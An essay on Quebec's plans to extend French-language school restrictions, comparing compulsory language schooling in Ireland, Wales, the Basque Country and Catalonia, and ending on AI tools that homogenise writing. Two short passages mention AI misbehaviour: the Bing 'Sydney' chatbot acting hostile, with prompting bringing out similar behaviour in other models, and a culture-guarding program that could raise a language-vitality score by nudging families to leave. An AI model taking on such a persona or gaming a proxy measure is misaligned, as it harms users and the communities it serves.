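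Global News' *Quebec tables bill to extend French language rules to adult education* (2026) reported that the government's figures suggested about three-quarters of students in English adult education would lose access. In a small English-language nursing programme in western Quebec, half of the 30 students had no certificate of eligibility. In The Equity's *WQSB denounces bill to limit English adult ed access*, the school board's director said that the French system had a waiting list for nursing and too few classrooms and teachers to take in these students. Under the bill, a thirty-year-old woman who wants to train as a nurse would lose her place because of where her mother went to primary school, and might not find one in French.

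The Parti Québécois, which wants Quebec to become independent, campaigned that September on extending the restrictions to CEGEPs (Dougherty, 2026, *PSPP would stop the children of immigrants from attending English CEGEPs*). It won a minority government in October. In his inaugural address on 2 December, Premier Paul St-Pierre Plamondon repeated the promise as part of a mission to secure the existence of a French-speaking people in a mostly English-speaking North America, according to a Canadian Press report on Global News.

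His minister for the French language, Pascal Bérubé, has announced a bill for 2027, the fiftieth anniversary of Bill 101. It would restrict English CEGEPs to students eligible for English schooling. Bérubé also supports renewing the override that protects Bill 96 and expires in June 2027. These details come from Head Topics' *Quebec Plans 2027 Bill to Reform French Language Charter*, an undated copy of a news report, but the premier's speech confirms the main plan.

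The government needs the votes of at least one opposition party, and all three have objected. The Conservative leader, Éric Duhaime, says the law already sends francophones and allophones to French public schools and that adults should make their own decisions about education. Québec Solidaire, a left-wing, pro-independence party, and the Liberals also appeal to adults' freedom of choice. The Liberals add that the restriction wouldn't increase the number of French speakers. If they are right, the plan isn't justified even for someone who shares its aim.

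Most of the debate depends on the distinction between children and adults, which is less clear than the parties suggest. Students usually start CEGEP at 17, so the plan to restrict their choice would often apply to minors. The government could also argue that a province that accepts the school rule for a 16-year-old can hardly call it tyranny for a 17-year-old. But under the school rule the province overrules parents who are choosing for a child, while under the CEGEP plan it would overrule a student who can already speak French, has had eleven years of schooling in it, and is making plans for her own life.

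The legal argument would change too, because section 23 covers only primary and secondary schooling. It gives nobody a right to an English college, so the province could not rely on the compromise that defeated the *Gosselin* families. A francophone student could argue that Quebec funds English colleges and closes them to her because of her parents' schooling. She might not win, because the rule sorts people by school records and not directly by language, and the judges in *Gosselin* left open how far the Canadian Charter's equality right covers language. If the legislature adds an override, she could probably get no more than a declaration.

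### What the four positions imply

Kymlicka's rationale for sending immigrants' children to French schools also applies to a nurse who arrived from Uganda at 25 and has never been to school in French. The rules for adults may even serve that rationale better than the CEGEP plan does, since most allophones who enter a CEGEP from a Quebec high school have already spent years in French classrooms. The rationale doesn't apply to francophones. A francophone who chooses an English college is using her culture to decide how to live, as Kymlicka thinks people should.

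Taylor's defence of laws that create future members of the community fits the school rule well but the CEGEP plan less well, because CEGEP students are already members. The province would be trying to keep them as members, and the more years of French schooling it has already required, the harder it is to explain why two more are essential.

Appiah's comparison with arranged marriage was weak against the school rule, but it is much closer for an eighteen-year-old who has applied to an English college, because she has plans of her own. Still, she isn't being forced into a whole way of life, and she could go to an English university afterwards because the plan covers only the colleges. Habermas could object that she has considered the heritage and made her choice, and that the law would treat that choice as a mistake. Waldron has less to object to on her behalf, since French gives her access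 to a very wide range of options. He would object to the law's purpose and to someone else deciding which options she needs.

Kukathas's objection to the school rule applies equally to the CEGEP plan. But he would be just as content if the province stopped paying for French and English colleges alike and let associations run their own, which isn't what the opposition parties mean by freedom of choice. His reliance on people's freedom to leave counts further against the plan, since two years of college in English would make it easier for a student who speaks little English to leave Quebec.

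None of the four positions strongly supports closing English colleges to francophones, though Taylor's could allow it if French were in serious enough danger. The judges in *Ford* suggested a better model when they let Quebec require French on signs but not exclude English. The province could similarly require every student in an English college to take French courses and pass a French examination, and it already does so in part. Before closing the colleges to francophones, it would have to show that these requirements are not enough.

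It could also ask the students. The school rule binds children who are too young to say whether they would accept the restriction to keep their neighbours French-speaking. A seventeen-year-old can answer that question, and so can a francophone in her second year at an English college, who knows what she would be giving up.

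## Whether compulsion keeps a language alive: Quebec, Ireland, Wales, the Basque Country and Catalonia

Quebec's plan to close English colleges to francophones assumes that more compulsory French schooling leads people to use more French. We can partly test this assumption, because several governments have tried to save a language through their schools. If a restriction fails, or does no better than good schools that families are free to choose, even Taylor would have no reason to support it.

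People can learn a language at school, never speak it elsewhere, and raise their children in another. Official statistics mostly record whether people can speak a language, so they are a better measure of what schools teach than of whether the language is used and passed on. Compulsion also takes different forms. Ireland and Wales require children to study the language as a subject, which doesn't prevent them from being taught in another. Catalonia made Catalan the main language of teaching in nearly all its schools, and Quebec restricts which children may attend school in a language other than French.

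### Quebec: who changed schools

The share of Quebec's allophone pupils attending French schools rose from 14.6% in 1971 to 89.4% in 2015, according to the Office québécois de la langue française, the province's language office. The share was about 20% in 1976–77, just before Bill 101, and still below half in 1980–81. It did not reach 80% until the late 1990s, partly because the law let families already in the English system stay there.

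The law almost certainly caused most of this change. Before the law, about four in five allophone families chose English schools, although French ones were open to them, free and often nearby. Quebec has chosen many of its immigrants since the late 1970s and favoured people who know French, so some later families would have picked French schools anyway. But that would hardly explain so large a reversal.

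Anglophones also became more likely to attend French schools. In 2015, 27.9% of pupils with English as their mother tongue did so, nearly 20 percentage points more than in 1976. Some had no choice, because their parents had not gone to school in English in Canada. Many others could have gone to an English school, but their parents presumably thought that French would help them find work in Quebec.

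Enrolment changed least among francophone families like those in *Gosselin*. About 98% of francophone pupils were already in French schools before 1977. The other 2%, perhaps 25,000 children, made up about a tenth of the English system. So the law's restriction on the majority's own members can have had only a small effect on enrolment at the time. A defender of the law can reply that English has since become more useful, and that many more of these families would now choose English schools if they could.

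Colleges offer a rough test of that reply, since the Office describes the choice between French and English colleges as free, although Quebec has since capped places in the English ones. More than nine in ten francophones still choose a French college, but their eleven years of French schooling beforehand may explain that choice. The enrolment figure counts against the CEGEP plan more than against the school rule, because it shows that most young francophones stay in French at college without being made to.

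### Quebec: homes, workplaces and departures

The law was meant to create a French-speaking society, but its results have been less dramatic outside school than in it. The share of Quebecers who spoke mainly French at home fell from about 81% in the 1971 census to about 78% in 2021. The share who spoke mainly English fell from about 15% to 10%, while other languages became more common at home. About 94% of Quebecers can hold a conversation in French.

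Since French-speaking families had few children in these decades and immigration was high, a nearly stable share of people speaking French at home is a fair result. About four in five people mainly used French at work in 2021. The census did not ask about language at work until 2001, so it has no figure from before the law for comparison.

Part of the result comes from people leaving. Quebec had about 789,000 English speakers in 1971. Between 1976 and 1981, it lost about 106,000 more English speakers to other provinces than it gained from them, twice the net loss of the previous five years. The language law was one reason, but the Parti Québécois had also come to power in 1976 promising a referendum on independence, and business had been moving to Toronto for years. When anglophones leave, the share of French speakers rises even if nobody speaks more French. Later surveys also leave out the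 parents who left and their children, so they miss the people who disliked the law most.

Enrolment in Quebec's English school sector fell accordingly, by 61.3% between 1971–72 and 2019–20, from 256,251 pupils to 99,042 (Ciamarra and Lamarre, 2021, *Baisse des effectifs dans le secteur scolaire anglophone du Québec*). Enrolment in the French sector fell by 28.8% over the same period, mostly because families had fewer children. If the English sector had shrunk only at that rate, it would have had about 83,000 more pupils in 2019–20.

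The rule also shrinks the English school sector a little with each generation, because a child who attends French schools usually can't pass on a right to English ones, even if she grows up to speak English at home. The Office québécois de la langue française's *Étude sur la langue d'enseignement au primaire et au secondaire* reports that the share of pupils on the island of Montreal eligible for English schooling fell from 27% in 2000 to 19% in 2021. Children staying in Quebec only temporarily received an average of 22% of authorisations a year from 2011 to 2021, up from 7.6% in the decade before.

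Bill 101's effect on the language people speak as adults is hard to measure because the law applied to all of Quebec at once. Ontario is a poor comparison, since French was never its majority language. A better test, though one limited to immigrants, would use the law's exceptions. An immigrant family with a child already in an English school in 1977 could usually send the younger ones there too, while a similar family whose eldest was about to start school could not. If the children of the second kind of family now speak much more French at home than those of the first, schooling probably made the difference.

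### Ireland: many speakers, few conversations

Soon after independence in 1922, Ireland required its primary schools to teach Irish. Until 1973, a pupil who failed Irish failed the whole Leaving Certificate, the final school examination, and could not get the jobs that depended on it. Pupils must still study Irish to the end of secondary school unless they have an exemption.

In the 1926 census, about 18% of people said they could speak Irish. In 2022 the figure was about 40%, or 1,873,997 people, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. But only 71,968 of them, less than 4%, spoke it daily outside the education system. Another 553,965 spoke it only within that system, and almost 473,000 never spoke it. The 2022 census also asked for the first time how well people spoke Irish. Of those who could speak it, 10% said very well, 32% said well and 55% said not well.

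Between 2016 and 2022 the number of people able to speak Irish rose by more than 6%, while the number speaking it daily outside school fell by 1,835. The Irish Times notes that this was the second census in a row with a fall in daily speakers.

Age helps explain the gap. The Irish Examiner's *Census* reports that 63% of Irish speakers aged 15 to 19 said they spoke it well or very well, compared with 27% of those aged 50 to 54. Schools may have improved, but people probably also forget. Deirdre Lynch, a statistician at the CSO, told RTÉ, the national broadcaster, that school-age children spoke Irish most often, and that use and fluency then dropped off. Someone who last had to speak Irish in an exam at eighteen has little reason to keep it up in an office where everyone speaks English.

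The Gaeltacht, the areas where Irish is officially the community's language, has had grants, jobs and Irish-speaking schools for decades. According to The Irish Times' *Census 2022* (2023), more than 106,000 people lived there in 2022, about 6,600 more than in 2016. Of these, 65,156 could speak Irish, but the number who spoke it daily fell by 325 to 20,261. *2022 Census* (2023), by the region's development authority, Údarás na Gaeltachta, presents this as a slight drop compared with the previous fall of 11%, and points to increases in Kerry and Waterford. New residents who don't speak Irish can make a community less Irish-speaking even if no Irish speaker changes her habits, and one such resident at a table may be enough to turn the conversation to English.

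More than two-thirds of Ireland's daily speakers now live outside the Gaeltacht. Some grew up in it, but others learned Irish at school and keep using it by choice. Parents outside the Gaeltacht have set up schools that teach through Irish, which no child has to attend. Gaeloideachas' *Preliminary Census results show pivotal role of Irish-medium Education* (2023) observes that counties with Irish-medium secondary schools have more people who speak Irish very well. Gaeloideachas supports these schools, and we can't tell from the comparison whether they produce fluent speakers or open where fluent parents already live. Still, we would expect some correlation if teaching through a language works better than teaching it as a subject.

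None of this shows that compulsion harmed Irish. Without it, fewer people would know any, and the parents who founded Irish-medium schools might never have become interested. But the Irish figures do show that a government can require nearly every child to study a language for over ten years without getting people to speak it. Ireland never tried Quebec's method of closing schools in the other language, and it is hard to see how it could have. By 1922 most Irish parents spoke only English, so such a law would have gone against nearly everyone's home language.

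### Wales: two counts of the same language

Wales made Welsh a compulsory school subject much later, for pupils up to the age of 14 from 1990 and up to 16 from 1999. Parents may also choose a Welsh-medium school, and about a fifth of children go to one. In 2017 the Welsh government published *Cymraeg 2050*, a strategy to reach a million Welsh speakers by 2050 and to raise daily use from 10% of the population to 20%.

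In the 2021 census, 538,000 people aged three and over, or 17.8%, said they could speak Welsh, down from 562,000, or 19%, in 2011. Most of the fall came from children. The share of 5- to 15-year-olds reported as able to speak Welsh, usually by their parents, fell from about 40% to 34%. The census took place in March 2021, after long school closures, and parents who had watched lessons at home may have judged their children's Welsh more strictly.

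But the Annual Population Survey, which interviews a sample of households, put the share of Welsh speakers at about 29% in the same year and about 28% since, or more than 800,000 people. That is most of the way to Wales's target, while the census figure would have to nearly double to reach it. The two counts differ in who answers and how, and a person who learned some Welsh at school may say yes to an interviewer and no on a form. The government measures its progress by the census, the stricter measure.

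Welsh speakers use their language far more than Irish speakers use theirs. In a government survey of 2019–20, just over half of Welsh speakers said they spoke it every day. Under 4% of Irish speakers speak Irish daily outside school, but the share rises to a third if we include those who speak it daily at school, as the Welsh figure does. The remaining difference probably comes from homes and places where people never stopped speaking Welsh. But Welsh is declining in those places. In Carmarthenshire, in the south-west, the share of people who speak it fell from 44% to 40% in ten years.

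The Welsh Language and Education (Wales) Act 2025 puts the target of a million speakers into law and raises the requirements for schools. It sorts schools into three categories by how much Welsh they use, and even those that teach mainly in English must do at least 10% of their teaching in Welsh. By 2050, every pupil should leave compulsory schooling as an independent speaker, able to hold an ordinary conversation without strain.

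The Act takes a middle course. It makes every child learn more Welsh but leaves parents free to choose a mainly English-speaking school. But schools will need many more teachers who speak Welsh, and young people who can hold a conversation in Welsh may have no one to speak it with. It is too early to know the results.

### The Basque Country: what parents chose

A 1983 decree by the Basque government let parents choose whether their children were taught in Spanish with Basque as a subject, in both languages, or in Basque with Spanish as a subject. Every child had to study some Basque, but no family had to accept it as the language of teaching.

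At first most parents chose schooling in Spanish, and only about one child in eight was taught in Basque. Now about two-thirds are, and more among the youngest, while fewer than a fifth are in the Spanish option. Many of the families choosing Basque speak only Spanish at home. This shift took place over forty years while the government kept the Spanish option, and it would seem unlikely under the model of 100 families.

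However, government policy influenced their choices. Many public jobs in the region require Basque, so a parent who wanted her son to be able to become a teacher or a police officer had a practical reason to enrol him in Basque-language schooling. On the earlier scale, the government had changed the price of the option. As demand for the Spanish option fell, fewer schools offered it, and some families who still want it may have to travel. This is milder than Quebec's rule, but it still burdens parents who disagree.

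The government's 2021 survey found that 36% of people aged 16 and over spoke Basque well, up from 24% in 1991. Among 16- to 24-year-olds, the share was about three-quarters, up from a quarter. Use has grown much less. About 22% of the region's people use Basque at least as much as Spanish. Researchers who listen to street conversations across the whole Basque-speaking territory hear Basque in about one in eight, a share that has hardly changed in twenty years.

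Some of the new speakers are comfortable only in Spanish, and others live in towns where few people would answer in Basque. The convention that Uriarte and Sperlich modelled also keeps many from using the Basque they know.

Basque is also spoken under two other governments, which allows the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this field. In Navarre, the neighbouring Spanish region, Basque has official status only in the north, and until 2015 public schools taught in Basque only in certain zones. The share of speakers rose from about 10% in 1991 to 14% in 2021. In the French Basque Country, where the language has no official status and Basque schools began as private initiatives, the share fell from about 26% in 1996 to 20% in 2021.

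Knowledge of Basque grew most where the state supported it most, and fell where the state did little. The three territories differ in many other ways, including how many people spoke Basque to begin with and how many retired people move in from elsewhere. But the pattern fits what defenders of state support would predict, and the Basque government achieved its growth without closing Spanish-language schooling to anyone.

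### Catalonia: a language everyone learns

Catalonia started from a stronger position. Under Franco's dictatorship, which ended in 1975, Spanish was the only language used in schools, but families kept speaking Catalan at home. In the early 1980s it was the native language of about half the population. The other half spoke Spanish, mostly because they or their parents had moved from elsewhere in Spain, and many could not speak Catalan.

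The Catalan parliament passed its Language Normalization Act in 1983 with one abstention and no votes against. Over the following years Catalan became the main language of teaching in all public and state-subsidised schools. Children with different home languages were taught together, so that all would finish school able to use both Catalan and Spanish. The demand for immersion, in which children learn a language by being taught in it, came partly from parents. Some of the first classes opened in Santa Coloma, a largely Spanish-speaking suburb of Barcelona, because parents there wanted their children to learn Catalan properly.

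This worked as a way to teach the language. In the Catalan government's 2023 survey, about 93% of people aged 15 and over understood Catalan and 80% could speak it. But the share who named Catalan as their usual language fell from 46% in 2003 to 36% in 2018 and about 33% in 2023.

Migration explains much of the fall. Catalonia's population grew by well over a million in those twenty years, mainly through immigration from other countries, and people who came as adults from places like Colombia or Pakistan never attended a Catalan school. The number of people who usually speak Catalan also fell, but by much less than their share of the population. Catalan might have declined more without immersion, but the survey can't show how much more.

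The evidence is better for the families the schools did reach. Caminal, Cappellari and Di Paolo (2021) used the fact that a person's birth year determined how much of their schooling came after the reform. They found that the reform improved native Spanish speakers' spoken Catalan, and that these better skills made them more likely to speak it with their children. Advocates of compulsory schooling most need this result, because it shows that people can learn a language at school that their parents did not speak and then pass it on.

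Courts have since limited Catalonia's school language policy. Spain's Constitutional Court accepted the policy in 1994, but in its 2010 ruling on the region's revised charter of self-government, it held that Spanish must also be a language of teaching. In 2020, Catalonia's high court ordered schools to give at least a quarter of their teaching in Spanish, and the order became final a year later. The Catalan parliament responded in 2022 with a law that rejects fixed percentages, and the high court referred that law to the Constitutional Court.

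Teaching a quarter of lessons in Spanish would leave Catalan as the main language of schooling, and most children hear plenty of Spanish outside school, so the dispute probably doesn't matter much for which languages pupils can speak. It matters more for whether Spanish-speaking families see the school as theirs.

### What schooling does to loyalty

Taylor defended the aim of creating members of the community, which takes more than teaching people its language. Two groups of economists have tested whether schools can create such members and reached opposite conclusions about Catalonia.

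Clots-Figueras and Masella (2013), in *Education, language and identity*, used a 2001 survey in which Catalans said whether they felt only Spanish, more Spanish than Catalan, equally both, more Catalan than Spanish, or only Catalan. The reform first affected pupils born in 1970, and younger people had been taught in Catalan for longer, up to ten years. They found that people taught in Catalan for longer felt more Catalan, even if their parents did not come from Catalonia. The reform also seemed to make people more likely to vote for parties that wanted more power for the region. Some scholars have since traced the independence movement to the schools.

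Everyone born in 1975 was the same age when the survey took place, so if 26-year-olds felt more Catalan than 50-year-olds, either their schooling or their age could be the reason. Clots-Figueras and Masella assumed that feelings change with age along a smooth curve, and attributed any departure from that curve to the reform. Their conclusion therefore depends on the shape of the curve.

Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2025), in *Bilingual Education and Identity*, repeated the test with 18,081 survey responses, collected from 2014 to 2020, from people born between 1950 and 1990. Having several years of surveys let them compare people born in the same year at different ages. They found almost no overall effect. Ten years of exposure made people about 5 percentage points less likely to feel only Catalan, from a starting level of 38%, and had no measurable effect on support for independence.

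They also reanalysed the 2001 survey. The effect disappeared when they allowed the curve to bend only once, instead of up to three times as in the original. They criticised one of the original measures, which counted people who felt equally Spanish and Catalan as having a Catalan identity. By that definition 87% of the 2001 sample had one, so there was little variation to explain.

The effect was small on average but differed by native language. The reform did not change the share of native Catalan speakers who felt only Catalan. Among native Spanish speakers, ten years of exposure reduced that share from 15% to about 6%. Exposure also made them less likely to regard Catalan as their own language or to support independence. Caminal and colleagues suggest that some of these families reacted against the schools by holding more firmly to a Spanish identity.

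Their version of the test is more convincing because it relies less on one assumption about age. But they surveyed people during the most bitter years of the conflict over independence, when many Spanish speakers may have stopped calling themselves only Catalan for reasons unrelated to school. If younger Spanish speakers reacted more strongly to those events than older ones, the test would wrongly attribute the difference to the reform. The earlier finding was that the same reform led Spanish speakers to use more Catalan with their children. People can apparently take up a language without taking up the identity that goes with it, which fits Taylor's later idea of French as a common public language better than it fits *survivance*.

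The clearest case of resistance comes from the United States, where several states banned German from their schools after the First World War. Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, studied Ohio and Indiana, which passed laws in 1919 against teaching in German, including in private schools, and neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. She traced 14,593 sons of German immigrants who lived in counties along the state borders in 1920 through the next two censuses. She then compared men young enough to have been at school under the ban with older men, in states with and without a ban.

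Men who had been at school under the ban were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group. They also gave their sons more distinctively German names, by about the difference between Ted and Adelbert. Fouka found from army records that they were about 7 points less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, when the average volunteering rate among younger men was 13%. The law had no such effect on the sons of Italian immigrants, who had few schools of their own.

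Fouka thinks parents compensated at home, and probably at church, for what the school had stopped providing. The reaction was strongest where Germans were a small minority and where more people belonged to the Lutheran church, which was the most committed to schooling in German. The effect on names disappeared among men with a German father and a non-German mother.

The study compares only four states, and its result for marriage is the least secure. That result weakened when Fouka tested it against randomly assigned bans, and Warren, summarising her paper in *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration*, gives an effect of about 1 percentage point on a base of 40%. The published article, *Backlash* (Fouka 2020), keeps the three main results. Warren also describes a study of immigrant children in general by Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer, which found that English-only laws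 had very little effect on the children's English, schooling or service in the war. Most of these children were learning English quickly anyway. Both studies can be right if the laws made little difference to most families and provoked those who cared most.

Even so, the ban did lasting damage to the language. The US Supreme Court struck down such laws for private schools in 1923, but most church schools never went back to teaching in German, and the number of high school pupils studying it did not recover. German Americans who felt more German still raised children who spoke English. Governments seem to be better at removing a language from schools than at changing how its speakers feel about it. People can also stay attached to their nation after they stop speaking its language, as happened in Ireland.

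This does not apply directly to the *Gosselin* parents, because Ohio's legislators were trying to assimilate a minority into the majority, while Quebec sends francophone children to school in their own family's language. Quebec's allophones are a closer match, but even they may speak Greek or Arabic wherever they like and send their children to Saturday classes in those languages.

Fouka (2023), in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, compares cases from several countries and suggests that for such policies to succeed, people must be able to reach the goal without too much effort, reaching it must bring good returns, and the state must enforce the rule. Nineteenth-century France met these conditions when it turned Breton and Occitan speakers into French speakers. Prussia's attempt to turn its Polish minority into Germans provoked resistance. Fouka counted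 Catalonia among the successes, relying on the 2013 study, but the newer work puts that in doubt.

Her conditions fit the language results fairly well too. Quebec enforced its rule, as Ireland did for decades. An immigrant's daughter in Quebec who learned French could expect to use it at work, but Irish rarely helped anyone earn a living outside the civil service and teaching. Basque parents faced no comparable rule, and the benefits of knowing Basque alone persuaded most of them.

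### How far the five places can be compared

| Place | What children must do | What families can choose | Who knows the language | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Attend French school unless eligible for English | College and university, private schools without subsidy | About 94% can converse in French (2021) | About 78% speak mainly French at home |
| Ireland | Study Irish as a subject | Irish-medium schools | About 40% (2022) | Under 4% of speakers daily, outside school |
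| Wales | Study Welsh to 16 | Welsh-medium schools | 17.8% in the census (2021), about 28% in surveys | Just over half of speakers daily, including at school |
| Basque Country | Study Basque as a subject | The main language of teaching | 36% of people over 15 speak it well (2021) | 22% use it at least as much as Spanish |
| Catalonia | Attend a school that teaches mainly in Catalan | Private schools without subsidy | About 80% can speak it (2023) | About 33% as their usual language |

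The last column measures different things in each row, so it can't be read as a ranking with compulsion at the top. An Irishwoman who greets her neighbour in Irish every morning counts as a daily speaker, while a Catalan who speaks Catalan at work and Spanish at home may not count as a usual speaker. The starting points differ even more. French was the language of four-fifths of Quebecers and Catalan the language of half of Catalans before any of these laws, while only a small minority spoke Irish in 1922. If the threshold model of Abrams and Strogatz is even roughly right, Quebec's rule may look successful partly because French was already in a position to succeed.

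Migration also changes every figure, whatever schools do. It lowered the share of Catalan speakers in Catalonia and of Irish speakers in the Gaeltacht, while the departure of anglophones from Quebec raised the share of French speakers there. A fair comparison would follow people who grew up in a place and stayed there, which a census does not do.

With those warnings, the evidence supports compulsory teaching of a language better than it supports closing off schools that teach in another one. Wherever a government taught a language to all children, more of them knew it, and teaching through the language did more than teaching it as a subject. The Basque Country got most of its children into Basque classrooms by offering a choice with strong incentives. The case for removing the choice is strongest for Quebec's newcomers in the 1970s, who could choose French schools but mostly chose English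 ones because English paid better. There is no comparable evidence for the francophones bound by the same law, since nearly all of them were already choosing French schools.

Quebec could learn more by studying admissions to its English CEGEPs, which have long had too few places and have often rejected applicants whose grades were slightly too low. Researchers could take francophones who just got in and those who just missed and went to a French college, and ask them ten years later which language they use at work and with their children. The two groups would be nearly alike except for the college. If those who studied in English still live mostly in French, the government would lose its main reason for closing the English colleges to later applicants.

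## What an AI system told to guard a culture should be allowed to do

Governments have tried to keep languages alive mainly through schools, offices and shop signs. But more and more writing and teaching now passes through large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use AI systems every month. These programs may wear away a small culture's habits without anyone intending it. A language board, a school or a church could also commission one to protect its culture, and would then have to decide what the program may do to members who want something else.

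### Why anyone would set such an aim

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the broadest argument. It describes culture as ideas, customs and stories that compete to spread. Until now, every custom has needed people to carry it on. Customs that helped people, such as a good recipe or a way of settling quarrels, tended to spread with them, and customs that badly harmed a community tended to disappear with it. This kept culture roughly in line with human interests. The paper argues that AI could weaken the link between culture and human interests because it is the first technology that could replace people in making, choosing and passing on culture.

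In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began calling itself Sydney and acting moody and sometimes hostile. Users shared its remarks, newspapers wrote about it, and the stories became training material for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

Their milder scenario resembles the situation of many minorities today. Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than ever, yet their peoples' cultures have little influence in the states around them. Human culture as a whole might end up in the same position. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, so the scenario is far from settled. But a Breton teacher's worry about software depends only on the smaller claim that a few popular programs make many people's language more alike, which researchers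 have begun to test.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants got suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

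The Indian writers accepted 25% of the suggestions and the Americans 19%. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without the suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers also trained a program to identify a writer's country. It was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote alone and 83.5% when they had suggestions. For the emails, which gave writers no reason to mention Diwali or biryani, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing.

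The suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups, so corrected grammar doesn't explain the change. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The first food the program suggested was always pizza or sushi, and sushi appeared in three of the Indians' essays, though no Indian writing alone had chosen it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that three essays prove little. The experiment also can't show whether the suggestions changed how anyone wrote afterward.

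A newer experiment suggests that the effect isn't specifically Western. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three difficult emails to a boss in their own language. The employees wrote one alone, one with a direct AI draft available, and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft available. The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and similar phrases per 100 words.

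When writing alone, the Japanese participants used more of these phrases than the Americans. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by an average of 3.70, while the apologetic draft changed it by only 0.23. For the Americans, the apologetic draft raised the count by 4.90 and the direct draft changed it by 0.53. Participants could edit or ignore the draft, yet it supplied 87% to 95% of the words in the average email they sent.

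These figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. Sakai and colleagues chose drafts that differed as much as possible, and left out people who hadn't asked for both drafts, including more than a third of the Americans. When nine words in ten come from a draft, the email will read like the draft. The result shows that people send much of what a program gives them, but it is weaker evidence about whether their own style has changed. The models they tested also wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so an ordinary tool would probably suit a Japanese user better than the direct draft did.

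*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals* (2026) had a model rewrite research abstracts, which weakened the traces of each author's native language. It calls this weakening an upper bound, because real researchers don't have a single program rewrite everything.

### How a shared program narrows the range

These experiments compare single pieces of writing. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model what might happen over time. They describe a person's style as a set of frequencies, such as how often she opens an email with an apology. In one version of their model, each writer gradually settles on

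(1 − λ)r + λq

where r is the style she prefers, q is the program's style, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures the pressure to conform.

Suppose one writer prefers to apologise in 80% of her emails and another in 20%, while the program does so in 30%. If λ, the weight each writer gives to the program's style, is 0.5, they settle at 55% and 25%, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 30. If λ is 0.9, they settle at 35% and 29%. When the company keeps retraining the program on its users' writing, and λ is the same for all of them, the program's style moves to the average of the styles they prefer, weighted by how much text each contributes. If 99% of the texts come from people like the second writer and the rest from people like the first, the program ends up apologising in about 21% of emails. A program that learns from everyone could therefore still hardly reflect a small culture.

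Thejaswi and colleagues next let writers choose how far to conform. Conforming makes a text clearer and wins approval, but each writer ignores the value of her distinctive style to others, so they may all conform more than is best for the group. The 100 families in the first version of the switching game were in the same position. A program that adapts to each writer can preserve the differences. These results come from theory and simulated data, so they show what could happen rather than how often it does.

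### Protection from the majority's software

In *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) start from Kymlicka's point that no state is culturally neutral, and describe minority rights as a way to set aside institutions, such as schools, that a minority can run by its own norms. A minority school can choose its own books, but it can't build its own large language model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes more text than most small languages have. So a school that adopts an ordinary model brings in the majority's assumptions.

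The quality of the service also differs by language. Abiri and Towfigh cite a 2025 test in which the best models answered 80.7% of questions correctly in English and 57.0% in Yoruba. They conclude that the law should regulate how companies train models, including which texts they use, because later adjustments change a model's answers without changing what it has learned. They also mention a proposal to link a general model to smaller ones, each trained on a particular community's knowledge and norms.

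Abiri and Towfigh may underestimate what adjustments after training can do, since the models in the email experiment wrote in either style on request. A minority school might get quicker results by demanding control over the program's settings than by waiting for a law on training. But the company that supplies the settings can also change them, so Abiri and Towfigh are right that the school remains dependent.

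They are asking for what Kymlicka calls an external protection, and his case for these applies well here. But if the school gets control of the program, it also gains a new power over its pupils, so Kymlicka's worry about a tribe that controls its own schools and land applies to the software too.

### Three objectives

Suppose a language board commissions a tutoring program for a small language and has to say what the program should try to achieve.

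The program could aim to satisfy each user's present wishes. This avoids judging anyone and would be a good rule if the program did not influence those wishes, but a pupil may ask for English lessons because the program explains things better in English. In the first version of the game, the program would help every family to switch, producing a result that none of them wanted. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) adds that people tend to reward agreement in the moment even when they say they prefer honesty. For example, a learner might give her highest marks to a tutor that never corrects her Irish.

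The board could instead tell the program to maximise a vitality measure, a number for how alive the language is, such as the share of local children who speak it. A number is easy to check, but a program can raise this one without adding any speakers. If 40 of 100 children speak the language and 20 of the others move away, the share rises from 40% to 50%. The departure of English speakers from Quebec similarly raised the share who spoke French. A program that advised families on schools and housing could cause such departures without anyone telling it to drive people out.

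*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses the political scientist James Scott's account of German forestry. Eighteenth-century foresters replaced mixed woods with evenly spaced trees, which were easy to count and gave more timber. The new forests were a commercial success and a model for other countries. But without the undergrowth and its animals, the soil became poorer and the trees more vulnerable to storms and disease, and this damage took generations to become obvious. A program that counts the minutes children spend speaking a language might similarly appear successful even if they speak it only for the program.

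A program can represent each culture reasonably well while the differences between cultures shrink. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, had 18 language models answer an international survey of values in the role of people from different countries, five countries at a time. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most varied set of answers differed by 36.12 on average, compared with 44.07 for the real countries. How well the models imitated each country was almost unrelated to how varied the group was (a correlation of −0.12).

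The diversity of a program's answers is worth measuring, but it is a poor target to maximise. Xu and colleagues estimate that random variation in the answers could account for 7 to 15 points of a score, so a program could seem more diverse by being erratic. They also represent each country by its most common answers, so a program that reproduced those perfectly would leave out the views of a Brazilian who disagrees with most Brazilians.

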